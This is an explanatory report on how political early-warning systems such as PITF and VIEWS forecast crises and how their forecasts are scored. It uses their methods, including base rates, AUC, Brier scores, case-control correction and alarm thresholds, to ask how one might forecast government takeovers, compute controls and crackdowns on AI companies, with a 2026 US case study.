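# What political early-warning systems teach about forecasting state actions on AI

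## Political early-warning systems and how their forecasts are scored

A political early-warning system regularly forecasts political crises, such as civil wars, coups and mass killings, so that someone can act before they happen. Governments have funded these systems since the 1990s, and academic researchers have built much of them. Typically, a statistical model compares current conditions in each country with those that preceded past crises, then lists the risk for each country. The forecasts are dated, so anyone can check them against what happened, and many have accumulated over thirty years.

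The results bear on the newer question of whether anyone can forecast what governments will do about artificial intelligence (AI). A state might take over a company that builds AI, limit the computing power that AI needs, or order a company to withdraw a model. Like a coup, such an act could come with little notice and seriously harm anyone unprepared.

### What the systems deliver, and to whom

Governments want these forecasts for the lead time. Goldstone (2008) points out in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* that preventive action needs planning, and planning has to start before the violence does. Schrodt (2017) puts the useful range at 6 to 24 months in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, since even a response to present conditions can take weeks or months to organize.

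Political early-warning systems differ in what they produce. Some rank countries by a risk score, and others give a probability that a crisis will begin. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run together, forecasts numbers of deaths. In December 2025, PRIO published a forecast of roughly 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026. The European Union's Global Conflict Risk Index multiplies the probability of violent conflict by its likely intensity to get one score per country, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*.

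A measure of how fragile a country is now does not count as early warning in this sense. In 2016, The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, contrasted early warning with the Fragile States Index, which scores each country's present stresses from 1 to 10 in fourteen categories. The index does not forecast what will happen next, so later events cannot show it to be wrong.

It is harder to find out what officials do with the forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a United Nations fund that supports VIEWS, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users but adds that PRIO rarely learns what they use the forecasts for because of political sensitivities. One exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that aims to write conflict forecasts into the rules that release money before a food crisis, though that mechanism has not launched. *How to Predict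 the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review of forecasting research for fp21, warns that policymakers often ignore predictions and that a more accurate forecast need not lead to a better policy. The evidence on these systems is therefore mostly about their accuracy, with much less on whether their warnings prevented anything.

### From the State Failure Task Force to the present

The first large American system dates from 1994, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up the State Failure Task Force, a panel of ten to fifteen scholars, at the request of senior policymakers. Its job, according to the self-description reproduced in LittleSis' *Political Instability Task Force*, was to assess and explain how vulnerable states were to instability and collapse. From 2002 the work continued under the name Political Instability Task Force (PITF). Schrodt dates the active use of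 its forecasting models only to about 2005. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presented the best-known of these models, which its builders said was more than 80 percent accurate. The web page that hosts their data lists the CIA as the funder.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its own system, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), in 2007. It used software to turn millions of news stories into records of who did what to whom. IARPA, the research agency that serves the US intelligence services, put more weight on human judgment. IARPA's *Our Programs* describes a forecasting tournament, launched in 2011, that collected millions of forecasts over four years. Later programs included one that mined public data for signs of coming events and another, described in IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, that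 combined human forecasters with machine models. IARPA also ran prize contests open to outsiders.

The main European systems are newer. VIEWS grew out of a European Research Council grant, as the EU's research database CORDIS records, and every month it publishes new forecasts for each of the next 36 months. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, first developed the conflict risk index in 2014. The index covers 140 countries, uses 22 variables and looks one to four years ahead. EU diplomats' staff then add what they know about particular countries. According to the Civil Protection Knowledge Network's *Launch of the revamped Science4Peace portal*, the index assesses a country's underlying risk and does not try to predict the outbreak of individual conflicts. VIEWS puts its forecasts and code online for anyone, while the EU's Science4Peace portal admits mainly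 officials of EU institutions and member states.

Many such projects have not lasted. Schrodt lists a US Army effort that ran from 2002 to 2005 and a Swiss one, FAST, from 2000 to 2008. A later version of the list, from his consultancy Parus Analytics, gives 2015 as the end of DARPA's ICEWS program. *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (Schrodt 2023) reports that the public ICEWS data series continued until March 2023 and that POLECAT, a dataset PITF developed, replaced it the next month.

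That is also about the last clear public sign that PITF was active. George Mason University, which hosts the task force's pages, has labeled several of them "Archived", and it is unclear whether the CIA still pays for the panel. IARPA survives, though its parent office has shrunk. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced that the office would lose nearly half its staff and more than $700 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025). The forecasting tournaments had finished well before the cuts. In April, IARPA (2026) announced five new programs, all focused on AI.

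In late 2026, the systems most clearly in operation are European. VIEWS (2026) released forecasts at the end of April that run to March 2029. The EU index is permanently based in the Commission and has steady funding from the EU's foreign-policy budget, while VIEWS depends on successive grants. Its UN-fund grant is worth $700,000 over 30 months, and PRIO admits that the database its team built in 2020–21 has become "extremely hard to maintain", partly because people left. Early-warning systems need staff to maintain them, but most funders have paid for research projects instead.

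### Onsets, country-years and tests on new cases

PITF's model forecasts onsets, which are the starts of new events in places where none was under way. VIEWS and the EU index also cover conflicts already in progress, which are easier to forecast because wars tend to continue. A forecast that a country at war in December will still be at war in January is usually right. Schrodt therefore describes the challenge as predicting when conflicts start and stop.

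Researchers count onsets by dividing history into country-years, each covering one country for one year. Following 150 countries for 20 years gives 3,000 country-years. If 30 of them contain an onset, the base rate is 1 percent a year. Careful researchers also exclude years in which a country was already in crisis, because no new crisis could begin then.

A model with enough variables can reproduce which countries had trouble in the past and still be useless for forecasting. Researchers guard against this with an out-of-sample test, which uses cases not used to build the model. PITF's scholars, for example, built a model on data from 1955 to 1994 and then used it to rank countries for each year from 1995 to 2004. Publishing a forecast before the events is a stricter test, because nobody can adjust the model after seeing the outcomes.

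### Scoring ten invented countries

Suppose a system gives ten countries the following probabilities of an onset next year. Officials treat any probability of 35 percent or more as an alarm. A year later, two countries, A and E, have had an onset.

| Country | Forecast | Alarm? | Onset? | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | Yes | Hit | 0.1600 |
| B | 40% | Yes | No | False alarm | 0.1600 |
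| C | 30% | No | No | Correct silence | 0.0900 |
| D | 20% | No | No | Correct silence | 0.0400 |
| E | 15% | No | Yes | Miss | 0.7225 |
| F | 10% | No | No | Correct silence | 0.0100 |
| G | 10% | No | No | Correct silence | 0.0100 |
| H | 5% | No | No | Correct silence | 0.0025 |
| I | 5% | No | No | Correct silence | 0.0025 |
| J | 5% | No | No | Correct silence | 0.0025 |

A hit is an alarm followed by an onset, and any other alarm is a false alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are hits, here one in two, or 50 percent. The system caught one of the two onsets and missed the other, E. To catch E, officials would have to lower the cut-off to 15 percent. That would produce five alarms, two of them hits and three false, and precision would fall to 40 percent. Where to put the cut-off depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined by statistics.

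The most obvious score, the share of countries the system got right, is a poor one. The system got eight of ten right, but a forecaster who never raised an alarm would have done just as well.

AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the event above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has two countries with an onset (A and E) and eight without one, which makes 16 pairs. A ranks above all eight countries without an onset. E ranks above five of them (F to J) and below three (B, C and D). The model therefore orders 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.81.

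AUC looks only at the order. Cut every forecast in the table by half and the AUC is still 0.81, even though the system now expects one onset in total where there were two. The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an onset and 0 for none:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. For country A the gap is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, and its square is 0.16. The ten squares add up to 1.20, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.12. More than half of the total comes from E, where the system was fairly confident and wrong. The halved forecasts score worse, at about 0.14. A Brier score means little on its own, so it is usually compared with the score from giving every country the base rate. A flat 20 percent for all ten countries scores 0.16, so the system did better than the base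 rate.

Claims of "80 percent accuracy" are common in this field, but "accuracy" refers to different measures. Schrodt means an AUC of around 0.8. Goldstone averages the share of crises that the model flagged and the share of stable countries that it did not flag. The invented system scores 69 percent by that method (the average of 50 and 87.5), although it classified 80 percent of the countries correctly.

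The example also has very few cases, with only ten countries and two onsets. If country E had had no onset, the same forecasts would have earned an AUC of 1 and a Brier score of 0.05. Real tests use many more country-years, but the same problem arises whenever the event is rare. Schrodt advises forecasters to pick targets that are neither too common nor too rare, because people can predict very common events without help, and it is hard to tell whether a model is any good at predicting very rare ones.

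### The argument for using the same methods on AI

This report covers three kinds of state action. A government takeover is any arrangement that gives the state the final say over a company's AI development, whether or not the state owns the company. Compute controls are binding limits on who may obtain, sell or use the chips and data centers needed for AI, or in what quantity. A crackdown is a compulsory measure against named AI companies, such as a blacklisting, a ban or an order to withdraw a model.

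The case for using early-warning methods to forecast state actions on AI rests on an analogy. Forecasters using these methods find past cases of a political event, work out how often it happens, look for conditions that came before it, and score their forecasts against what follows. This procedure isn't specific to civil war, so it should also work for state actions on AI if they resemble political instability in the respects that make it work. The argument needs five premises.

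1. The event can be defined. Two people who apply the same written rule to the same facts must agree on whether it happened. The EU index has such a rule for armed conflict: at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. For AI, the rule would have to settle, for example, whether a government that buys a minority stake in a company has taken it over.

2. Enough comparable past cases exist to give a rate. A rate needs a count of events and a count of the occasions on which the event could have happened. Both come from a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. For a takeover of an AI company, that class might contain earlier state seizures of firms in other strategic industries.

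3. Measurable conditions precede the event. The quantitative models assume, in Goldstone's account, that the levels of a limited number of variables largely determine a country's risk. Slow-changing conditions make a country prone to crisis, and a trigger such as an assassination or a rigged election may then set one off. The models measure the conditions, while the timing of the trigger stays unpredictable. Applied to AI, the premise is that some governments are visibly more prone to act than others before any particular incident moves them.

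4. The public record is complete enough. A model cannot sort the world's countries if it has data on only half of them. Gaps that follow a pattern do a different kind of damage. fp21 gives the example of a dataset on diplomatic meetings that draws only on the news and so leaves out secret diplomacy. Talks between officials and AI companies could leave a similar hole.

5. The relationships hold still. The conditions that came before the event in the old data must go on coming before it in the years that the forecast covers. Otherwise the model drifts, which means that it stops working although nobody has changed it.

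Some of these premises can fail without invalidating the others. Without a definition, forecasters have nothing to count or score. If the definition and the past cases are sound but no measurable condition precedes the event, a forecaster can still give a base rate, but it will be the same for every government and every year. Failures of the fourth and fifth premises are harder to notice, because a model with missing data or outdated relationships still produces probabilities that look just like good ones.

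## Deciding what counts as the event

A forecaster's definition of civil war determines much of the forecast before they look at any particular country. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths instead of the EU index's 25, far fewer conflicts count as civil wars, and every country's probability of having one next year is lower.

### PITF's rules

PITF counted crises in countries with more than 500,000 people. Goldstone and colleagues set out its rules and applied them to the years 1955 to 2003. A civil war must involve state forces and kill at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. It begins in the first year with at least 100 deaths. Once three years in a row have stayed below 100, the researchers date its end to the first of those years.

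These rules suit historians better than forecasters. Suppose a conflict kills 150 people a year. It passes 1,000 deaths only in its seventh year, and the researchers then date its onset to the first. Anyone scoring a forecast at the end of that first year would have marked the country as peaceful. The EU index avoids this problem because the 25 deaths it requires must all fall within one calendar year.

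PITF also counts "adverse regime changes", most of which are shifts from democracy toward authoritarian rule. The usual test is a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which rates regimes from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy) in 21 steps. A country that falls from 8 to 2 in two years meets the test, but one that falls from 8 to −2 by losing a point a year does not, even though it ends up less democratic. The collapse of central authority (Somalia in the early 1990s), a radical revolution (Iran in 1979) and the contested break-up of a state (Yugoslavia in 1991) count whatever the score. Czechoslovakia's negotiated split in 1993 does not count, and neither do peaceful transitions to democracy.

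The remaining crises are genocides and "politicides", which are campaigns of extreme violence against a communal or political group. Goldstone and colleagues give no minimum death toll for them.

Crises often overlap or follow one another, so PITF merged events in the same country into one episode if they overlapped or if fewer than five years separated the end of one from the start of the next. Of the resulting 141 episodes, 71 were "complex", meaning they combined several types of crisis, 44 were regime changes, 25 were civil wars and one was a politicide. The data covered about 7,500 country-years, so an episode began in 1.9 percent of them.

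That figure depends a good deal on merging. A complex episode contains at least two events, so counting them separately would give at least 212 events over the same period, or 2.8 per 100 country-years. A forecaster interested only in civil wars that occurred without any other crisis would have 25 cases, about one for every 300 country-years.

### What pooling gains and what it costs

PITF's model treats all these types of crisis as one outcome, "instability". The main gain is more cases. The model needed reliable data from two years before each onset, which left 117 usable onsets. The twelve revolutionary wars and thirteen ethnic wars would have been too few on their own to support much of a model. Pooling also makes some sense because genocides almost always follow other kinds of instability, so counting each event separately would treat one national breakdown as several independent pieces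 of evidence.

Pooling different crises as "instability" mixes events with different causes. A bloodless coup and a long ethnic war may have little in common, and officials can't tell from a warning of "instability" which one to prepare for. If some condition makes coups more likely and ethnic wars less likely, it may appear to have no effect in a pooled model. Goldstone and colleagues reply that their model accurately forecast both civil wars and democratic reversals, which suggests common causes. This is evidence for pooling, but half the episodes combined more than one type of crisis, so it is hard to test the types separately.

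Pooling can also hide trends. In the 1980s there were more revolutionary and ethnic wars but fewer regime changes, so the changes partly cancel out in a combined count. By the mid-2000s, civil wars had dropped sharply while democratic reversals had increased, so whether the world seemed calmer depended on which of the two was counted. PITF's combined count fell from 28 onsets in 1985–1994 to 17 in 1995–2003.

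Some coding choices matter much less. PITF left out newly independent countries because they had no data from two years earlier. Adding them, using data from after independence, did not significantly change the findings.

The unit of observation also affects how rare an event looks. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) forecasts monthly conflict deaths for 13,110 map cells in Africa and the Middle East, each half a degree on a side. In an average month, fewer than 0.4 percent of cells, or about 50 at most, had any deaths. For the region as a whole, the chance of at least one death in a month would be close to 100 percent. Because so many cells were empty, good and mediocre forecasts got almost the same score. The paper had to use a simulation to show that the small gaps between the models' scores probably reflected sizable differences in quality.

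### Three ladders of state action on AI

Terms for state action on AI are less precisely defined than PITF's. People use "nationalization" for anything from a large government contract to outright state ownership, and a forecast of one is weak evidence about the other. The table sorts the main actions into three lists, with compulsion increasing down each.

| Ladder | Rung | What the state does | Common words |
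|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1. Contract | Buys services that the company is free to refuse | "Partnership" |
| | 2. Minority stake | Buys less than half of the company | "Government stake", "partial nationalization" |
| | 3. Compelled production | Legally obliges the company to make something or to serve the state first | "Commandeering" |
| | 4. Majority ownership | Acquires more than half of the company, or all of it | "Nationalization" |
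| | 5. State-run project | Directs the development work itself | "Manhattan Project for AI" |
| Compute controls | 1. Reporting duty | Makes companies disclose large chip purchases, data centers or training runs | "Registration" |
| | 2. Export license | Requires permission before a seller ships chips abroad | "Export controls", "chip ban" |
| | 3. Usage cap | Limits how much computing power a developer may use | "Compute cap" |
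| Crackdown | 1. Investigation | Demands documents and answers from a named company | "Probe" |
| | 2. Blacklisting | Bars agencies or other firms from dealing with the company | "Blacklist", "ban" |
| | 3. Withdrawal order | Makes the company stop offering a model | "Recall", "ban" |

"Ban" is the least useful of these words, since it can mean a refused export license, a blacklisting or a withdrawal order. "Soft nationalization" is not much better, because it usually means state influence without ownership, which could be a contract or compelled production.

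A state intervention counts as the event, a government takeover, only if it gives the government the final say over a company's AI development. That normally comes with majority ownership or a state-run project. Compelled production qualifies only if the state also decides what the company develops. Requiring the company to fill the army's orders first is not enough. A minority stake would qualify if it came with a veto over which models the company trains or releases. The terms attached to a stake therefore matter more than its size, though the size is easy to look up.

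A measure counts as a compute control if it is at least as strict as an export license requirement. A reporting duty does not count, because it does not limit what anyone may buy or use. For crackdowns, the threshold is blacklisting. An investigation can force a company to hand over documents, but it may end without restricting the company's business, so it is better treated as a warning sign.

The actions are ranked by how forceful they are, but a government doesn't have to take them in sequence. It could order a company to withdraw a model without investigating it first.

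### A hard case: would the US enact an "AI safety" measure in 2026?

The forecasting site Metaculus ran a 2026 contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). One of the questions was Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. A copy on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gives Metaculus's summary of the criteria. To count, a measure must meet four conditions:

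1. It is a federal law or an executive order, enacted during 2026.
2. It introduces at least one new safety requirement for a private entity that develops or deploys AI models.
3. The requirement is meant to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or potential for misuse. Examples include mandatory risk assessments, safety evaluations, incident reports and limits on deployment.
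4. The requirement applies because of how capable or general-purpose the model is. Rules for a particular application, audience or type of content do not count, nor do rules on privacy, copyright or federal procurement.

In early January 2026, the price on Manifold was 37 percent, though hardly anyone had traded. The market became more active in May. According to *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed on May 6 that the administration was studying a mandatory security review of frontier models before release, similar to how regulators evaluate drugs. The price rose about 12 points to 31 percent. One trader's bot, which had put the chance at 12 percent seven weeks earlier, raised its estimate to 45 percent because a mandatory review would meet the criteria. The price then slipped to 26 percent. Late that month, *The AI Safety Executive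 Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) reported that the White House had canceled the signing ceremony for a first AI safety order.

On June 2, President Trump signed a different kind of order, one with a voluntary review. Metaculus listed the "watered down" order as a reason for lower odds, and by late July its 820 forecasters put the chance at 21 percent. Manifold and Metaculus have different forecasters, so these figures don't form a single series, but the decline is consistent with the order's terms.

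The June order meets the first condition but not the second. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order's deadlines and instructions bind federal agencies, but no company has to take part. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* likewise says the order "asks" companies to share previews.

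Even a mandatory version might have caused a dispute over the fourth condition. The order selects models by their cyber capabilities, and forecasters could disagree about whether that counts as a "general capability level". The government measures those capabilities with a classified benchmark, so outsiders could not easily check which models the order covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an export directive from the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The directive was compulsory and restricted deployment, and one company is enough because the criteria refer to "any private entity". But it fails the first condition because a directive or letter to a company is neither a statute nor an executive order.

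| Action in 2026 | Law or executive order? | Compulsory for a company? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review order, June | Yes | No | No |
| Export directive to Anthropic | No | Yes | No |
| White House accord, September | No | No | No |

The US government made a leading AI company suspend a model, the top rung of the crackdown ladder, yet the right answer to the contest question is still "no". A reader who saw only the headline and the 21 percent figure could easily have concluded that compulsory action of any kind was unlikely.

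Six companies signed the accord in the table's last row, a one-page safety pact, on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It includes outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pact had no enforcement mechanism, that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that Congress was at an impasse. In early December the companies agreed to dates, including a December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors. The pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

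As of December 6, 2026, none of these actions meets the criteria, and less than four weeks remain. Congress is very unlikely to pass a qualifying law in that time. An executive order needs only a signature, so a "yes" is still possible, but the chance is probably no more than a few percent.

Other questions with similar headlines define the event differently. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* requires a bill signed into law, so an executive order would not count. It stood at 28 percent in mid-May, and a copy in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed 9 percent in early June. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, which refers to an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, accepts either a law or a final agency rule. It stood at 35 percent in June, with little trading.

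In May, Polymarket's question traded slightly above the Manifold copy of the contest question. This is odd because Polymarket's question excluded executive orders and the Manifold copy included them, and the White House was studying an order, not a bill. Traders may have been reacting to the headline rather than the detailed terms. Polymarket's price may also have been higher because its list of qualifying provisions includes bans on specific AI systems, which might not meet the contest's fourth condition.

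### Rules for writing resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine whether a forecasting question is settled as yes or no. These cases suggest nine rules for writing them.

1. Specify the rung and the legal form separately. If the aim is to forecast compulsion, count any instrument that a company can be punished for ignoring, including a letter. If only legislation matters, put that in the headline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* does this.

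2. Describe what the measure does and do not rely on its name. On the day of the September accord, Trump also ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu reported. A question that depended on the words "artificial intelligence" could miss the next order. The accord itself goes by two names, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

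3. Define each term that could change the answer. In the comments on Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, traders disagreed about an option on "risk categories". One pointed out that almost any AI law sets some criterion for which systems it covers, and so arguably creates two categories.

4. Decide borderline cases in advance. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court*, about blocking California's AI safety law, says that a temporary restraining order counts and so does a ruling that any single provision is illegal. Real drafts make good tests. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* asks whether Congress will override state AI laws, and it cites the page and line of a pending bill that would be enough for a "yes".

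5. Ask about one event at a time. The State of AI Report's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* tracks a two-part prediction whose first part came only partly true. Trump did sign an order against state AI laws, but it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and did not try to nullify them directly. Two separate questions would have given two clear answers.

6. Say which date counts. The June order has a signing date (June 2), a publication date (June 5) and a deadline 60 days after signing for its main framework. A question that closed on June 3 would have needed to say which one mattered. The criteria should also cover a measure that a court suspends before it takes effect.

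7. Plan for secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for AI. If the text may stay secret, the criteria should say what other evidence is enough, such as a company's securities filing or reports from two news organizations, and how long to wait for it.

8. Ask about the whole ladder. A set of questions can share one deadline and each ask whether the state will reach a given rung or a higher one. The probabilities then cannot rise from one rung to the next. A forecaster who gives 3 percent to "compelled production or higher" and 5 percent to "majority ownership or higher" has made a mistake. The answers also show how far a government went, which a single question about nationalization would not.

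9. Test the draft on past cases. Two people should apply it separately to the same list of real government actions, including some that nearly qualify. Wherever they disagree, the wording needs more work.

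## Base rates and false alarms

By PITF's definitions, a crisis began in only 2 percent of country-years. Its 2010 model became known for being more than 80 percent accurate, but officials who apply it to the whole world at that level of accuracy will get about thirteen false alarms for every correct one.

### How PITF compared onsets with stable countries

Collecting detailed data on every peaceful country-year takes a lot of work and adds little. Goldstone and colleagues therefore borrowed the case-control method from medicine, which compares people who have a rare disease with similar people who do not. Their cases were the 117 onsets with usable data. For each onset, they drew three controls at random from stable countries in the same region and year.

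For an onset of instability in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, the researchers picked three other countries in the region that had none from 1965 to 1971. They compared all four as they stood in 1967, two years before the onset. Because the controls came from the same region, the model could not score well just by learning that African countries had more crises than European ones. The researchers drew three separate sets of controls and got virtually the same results from each.

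The model used four variables to give each country-year a risk score. To turn the scores into yes-or-no forecasts, the researchers chose the cut-off at which the model misclassified about the same percentage of onsets and controls. It then classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the controls correctly. It did about as well on civil wars alone and better on regime changes, where it classified 87.8 percent of both onsets and controls correctly. Forecasting four years ahead instead of two lowered accuracy to 75 percent.

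### What 80 percent accuracy means in an ordinary year

These percentages measure how often the model flagged the countries that had an onset. But officials want to know how likely an onset is once the model has flagged a country. That probability is the model's precision, which depends on the base rate.

In PITF's sample, one country-year in four came before an onset, because there were three controls for each case. The model flagged about 94 of the 117 onsets and 64 of the 351 controls, so its precision was about 60 percent. The world has far more stable countries than that. With 160 countries and PITF's base rate of 1.9 percent, about three countries a year have an onset and 157 do not. If the model is right about 80 percent of each group:

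- Hits: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4
- False alarms: 0.2 × 157 = 31.4
- Precision: 2.4 / (2.4 + 31.4) = 7 percent

The model separates the two groups as well as it did in the sample, but it produces more false alarms because it is applied to a much larger number of stable countries.

The results of PITF's out-of-sample test on 1995–2004 matched this arithmetic almost exactly. Each year, Goldstone and colleagues updated the model with new data and counted the riskiest fifth of countries as alarms. Over the ten years, 18 of the 21 onsets occurred in flagged countries. But the model also flagged 233 country-years in which no onset followed, so its precision was 18 out of 251, or 7 percent.

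A forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right in about 98 percent of these country-years, compared with 81 percent for the model. The model was still informative, because a flagged country was about 24 times as likely to have an onset as an unflagged one (7 percent versus 0.3 percent). Officials could rely on its low scores much more than its high ones, since 992 of the 995 country-years outside the riskiest fifth passed without an onset.

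The way the original sample was chosen could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. Controls had to be stable for at least two years before the year of observation and four years after it, which removed countries that had just come out of a crisis or were about to enter one, probably the hardest to classify. The exclusion probably made little difference, because the 1995–2004 test included many of these countries and the model still classified 86 percent of onsets and 81 percent of stable country-years correctly. However, the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, so they had already seen most of the test period. The model put three of the four onsets that were new to the data in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

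The matched sample also explains the high figure in Goldstone's 2008 report, where roughly 90 percent of countries in the riskiest tenth had a crisis within two years. In the worldwide ranking for 1995–2004, the riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, a rate of 11 percent.

Forecasting a single year is a strict test, though. If the model flags a country every year from 1995 and the crisis comes in 1998, the first three alarms count as false. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. These estimates fit the lower figure, because an annual risk of 11 percent compounds to about 45 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. The model is much better at identifying countries that will eventually have a crisis than at predicting the year.

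### Correcting the probabilities

Case-control sampling also distorts the estimated probabilities. A standard model fitted to PITF's sample would produce probabilities as if a quarter of all countries experienced an onset. King and Zeng (2001) explain how to correct this in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*.

Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts the logarithm of the odds of an event. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability:

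ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a predictor and each β after the first measures that predictor's effect. β₀ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. Including too many onsets in the sample raises the constant but does not bias the other coefficients, so only the constant needs correcting:

corrected β₀ = estimated β₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the proportion of cases in the world that are onsets, and ȳ is the proportion in the sample. With τ = 0.019 and ȳ = 0.25, the expression in square brackets is about 17, so the correction divides the odds of every forecast by 17. A raw forecast of 25 percent becomes 1.9 percent, which is the base rate. A raw 50 percent becomes 5.5 percent, 80 percent becomes 19 percent, and 95 percent becomes 52 percent.

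The correction requires a known τ and a sample that contains all the events, or a random selection of them, plus a random selection of the non-events. PITF's controls were random only within each region and year. To estimate actual risk, Goldstone and colleagues refitted the model without the matching, added a term for each region, and then applied King and Zeng's adjustment.

The correction doesn't change the ranking of countries, so the AUC and the 7 percent precision of an alarm for the riskiest fifth stay the same. The Brier score changes, and so does any decision that depends on the probability itself.

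PITF's predecessor, the State Failure Task Force, published forecasts without this correction. King and Zeng (2001) pointed this out in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, which they describe as the first independent scholarly evaluation of the task force's work. King (2005) gives two examples in a blog post titled *State Failure*. The task force put the probability of failure at 72 percent for Brazil and 45 percent for Somalia, but its model, correctly interpreted, implied 11 percent and 4 percent. King and Zeng also concluded that the task force had exaggerated how well its models forecast. They improved the models in several other ways, including with neural networks, but this correction made the largest difference.

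Some of the task force's results were probably closer to the truth than others. Its members told King and Zeng that they had sometimes calculated relative risks, meaning how many times riskier one country is than another, by a method that doesn't need the correction. King and Zeng called the task force's data the best on state failure to date, and they support the sampling method as long as researchers correct for it. In one of their own datasets, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries involved a war. They calculate that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with little effect on the conclusions.

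Logistic regression has a second problem, which pushes the other way. When events are scarce, it tends to make them look even less likely than they are. King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the constant, for a simple model with one predictor whose effect is already known:

error ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / (n × π̄ × (1 − π̄))

Here n is the number of observations and π̄ is the average probability of the event. The error is negligible for 7,500 country-years with a base rate of 1.9 percent, but for 200 country-years with two events, the estimated odds are about 22 percent too low. A model of state actions on AI would be fitted to a record closer to the second case.

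### Setting an alarm threshold

PITF set its cut-off to equalize the rates of false alarms and misses, without considering how harmful each kind of error is. Because stable countries far outnumber unstable ones, similar error rates produce very different numbers of errors. The 1995–2004 test produced 233 false alarms and three misses.

A threshold based on costs works differently. Suppose that preparing for a crisis costs $2 million whether or not the crisis comes, and that preparation prevents $102 million of damage if it does. A false alarm then wastes $2 million. A miss costs $100 million, which is the damage that preparation would have prevented minus the $2 million saved. An alarm is worth raising if:

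p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, this simplifies to:

p > 1/(1 + C)

In the example C is 50, so officials should prepare whenever the probability is above about 2 percent. If the same preparation prevented only $12 million of damage, C would be 5 and the threshold would rise to 17 percent. The calculation should include only the damage that a warning could prevent, which may be much less than the total, so even a terrible catastrophe is a poor reason for an alarm if nobody can reduce the damage.

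Any threshold implies a value for C, the number of false alarms considered as bad as one missed event, even if nobody chose that value deliberately. King and Zeng calculated the value implied by the State Failure Task Force's threshold of 25 percent. Without correcting for sampling, C is 3. After the correction, the threshold is a probability of only 1.6 percent and C is about 60, so the task force was in effect treating a missed state failure as about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng note that people living in the countries at risk might consider even 60 too low, and they suggest surveying policymakers about what ratio they would choose.

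The 1995–2004 results can be used to compare thresholds. The figures for the riskiest tenth are approximate.

| Countries flagged each year | Alarms over ten years | Onsets caught | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra onset caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest tenth | 125 | 14 | 111 | 11% | 8 |
| Riskiest fifth | 251 | 18 | 233 | 7% | 31 |
| All countries | 1,246 | 21 | 1,225 | 1.7% | 331 |

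Expanding the list from the riskiest tenth of countries to the riskiest fifth catches four more onsets but adds about 122 false alarms, or roughly 31 for each extra onset caught. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 31 times as bad as a false alarm. An official who considers a miss 20 times as bad should stop at the riskiest tenth, and one who considers it 60 times as bad should use the riskiest fifth. Flagging every country makes sense only if a miss is more than 331 times as bad.

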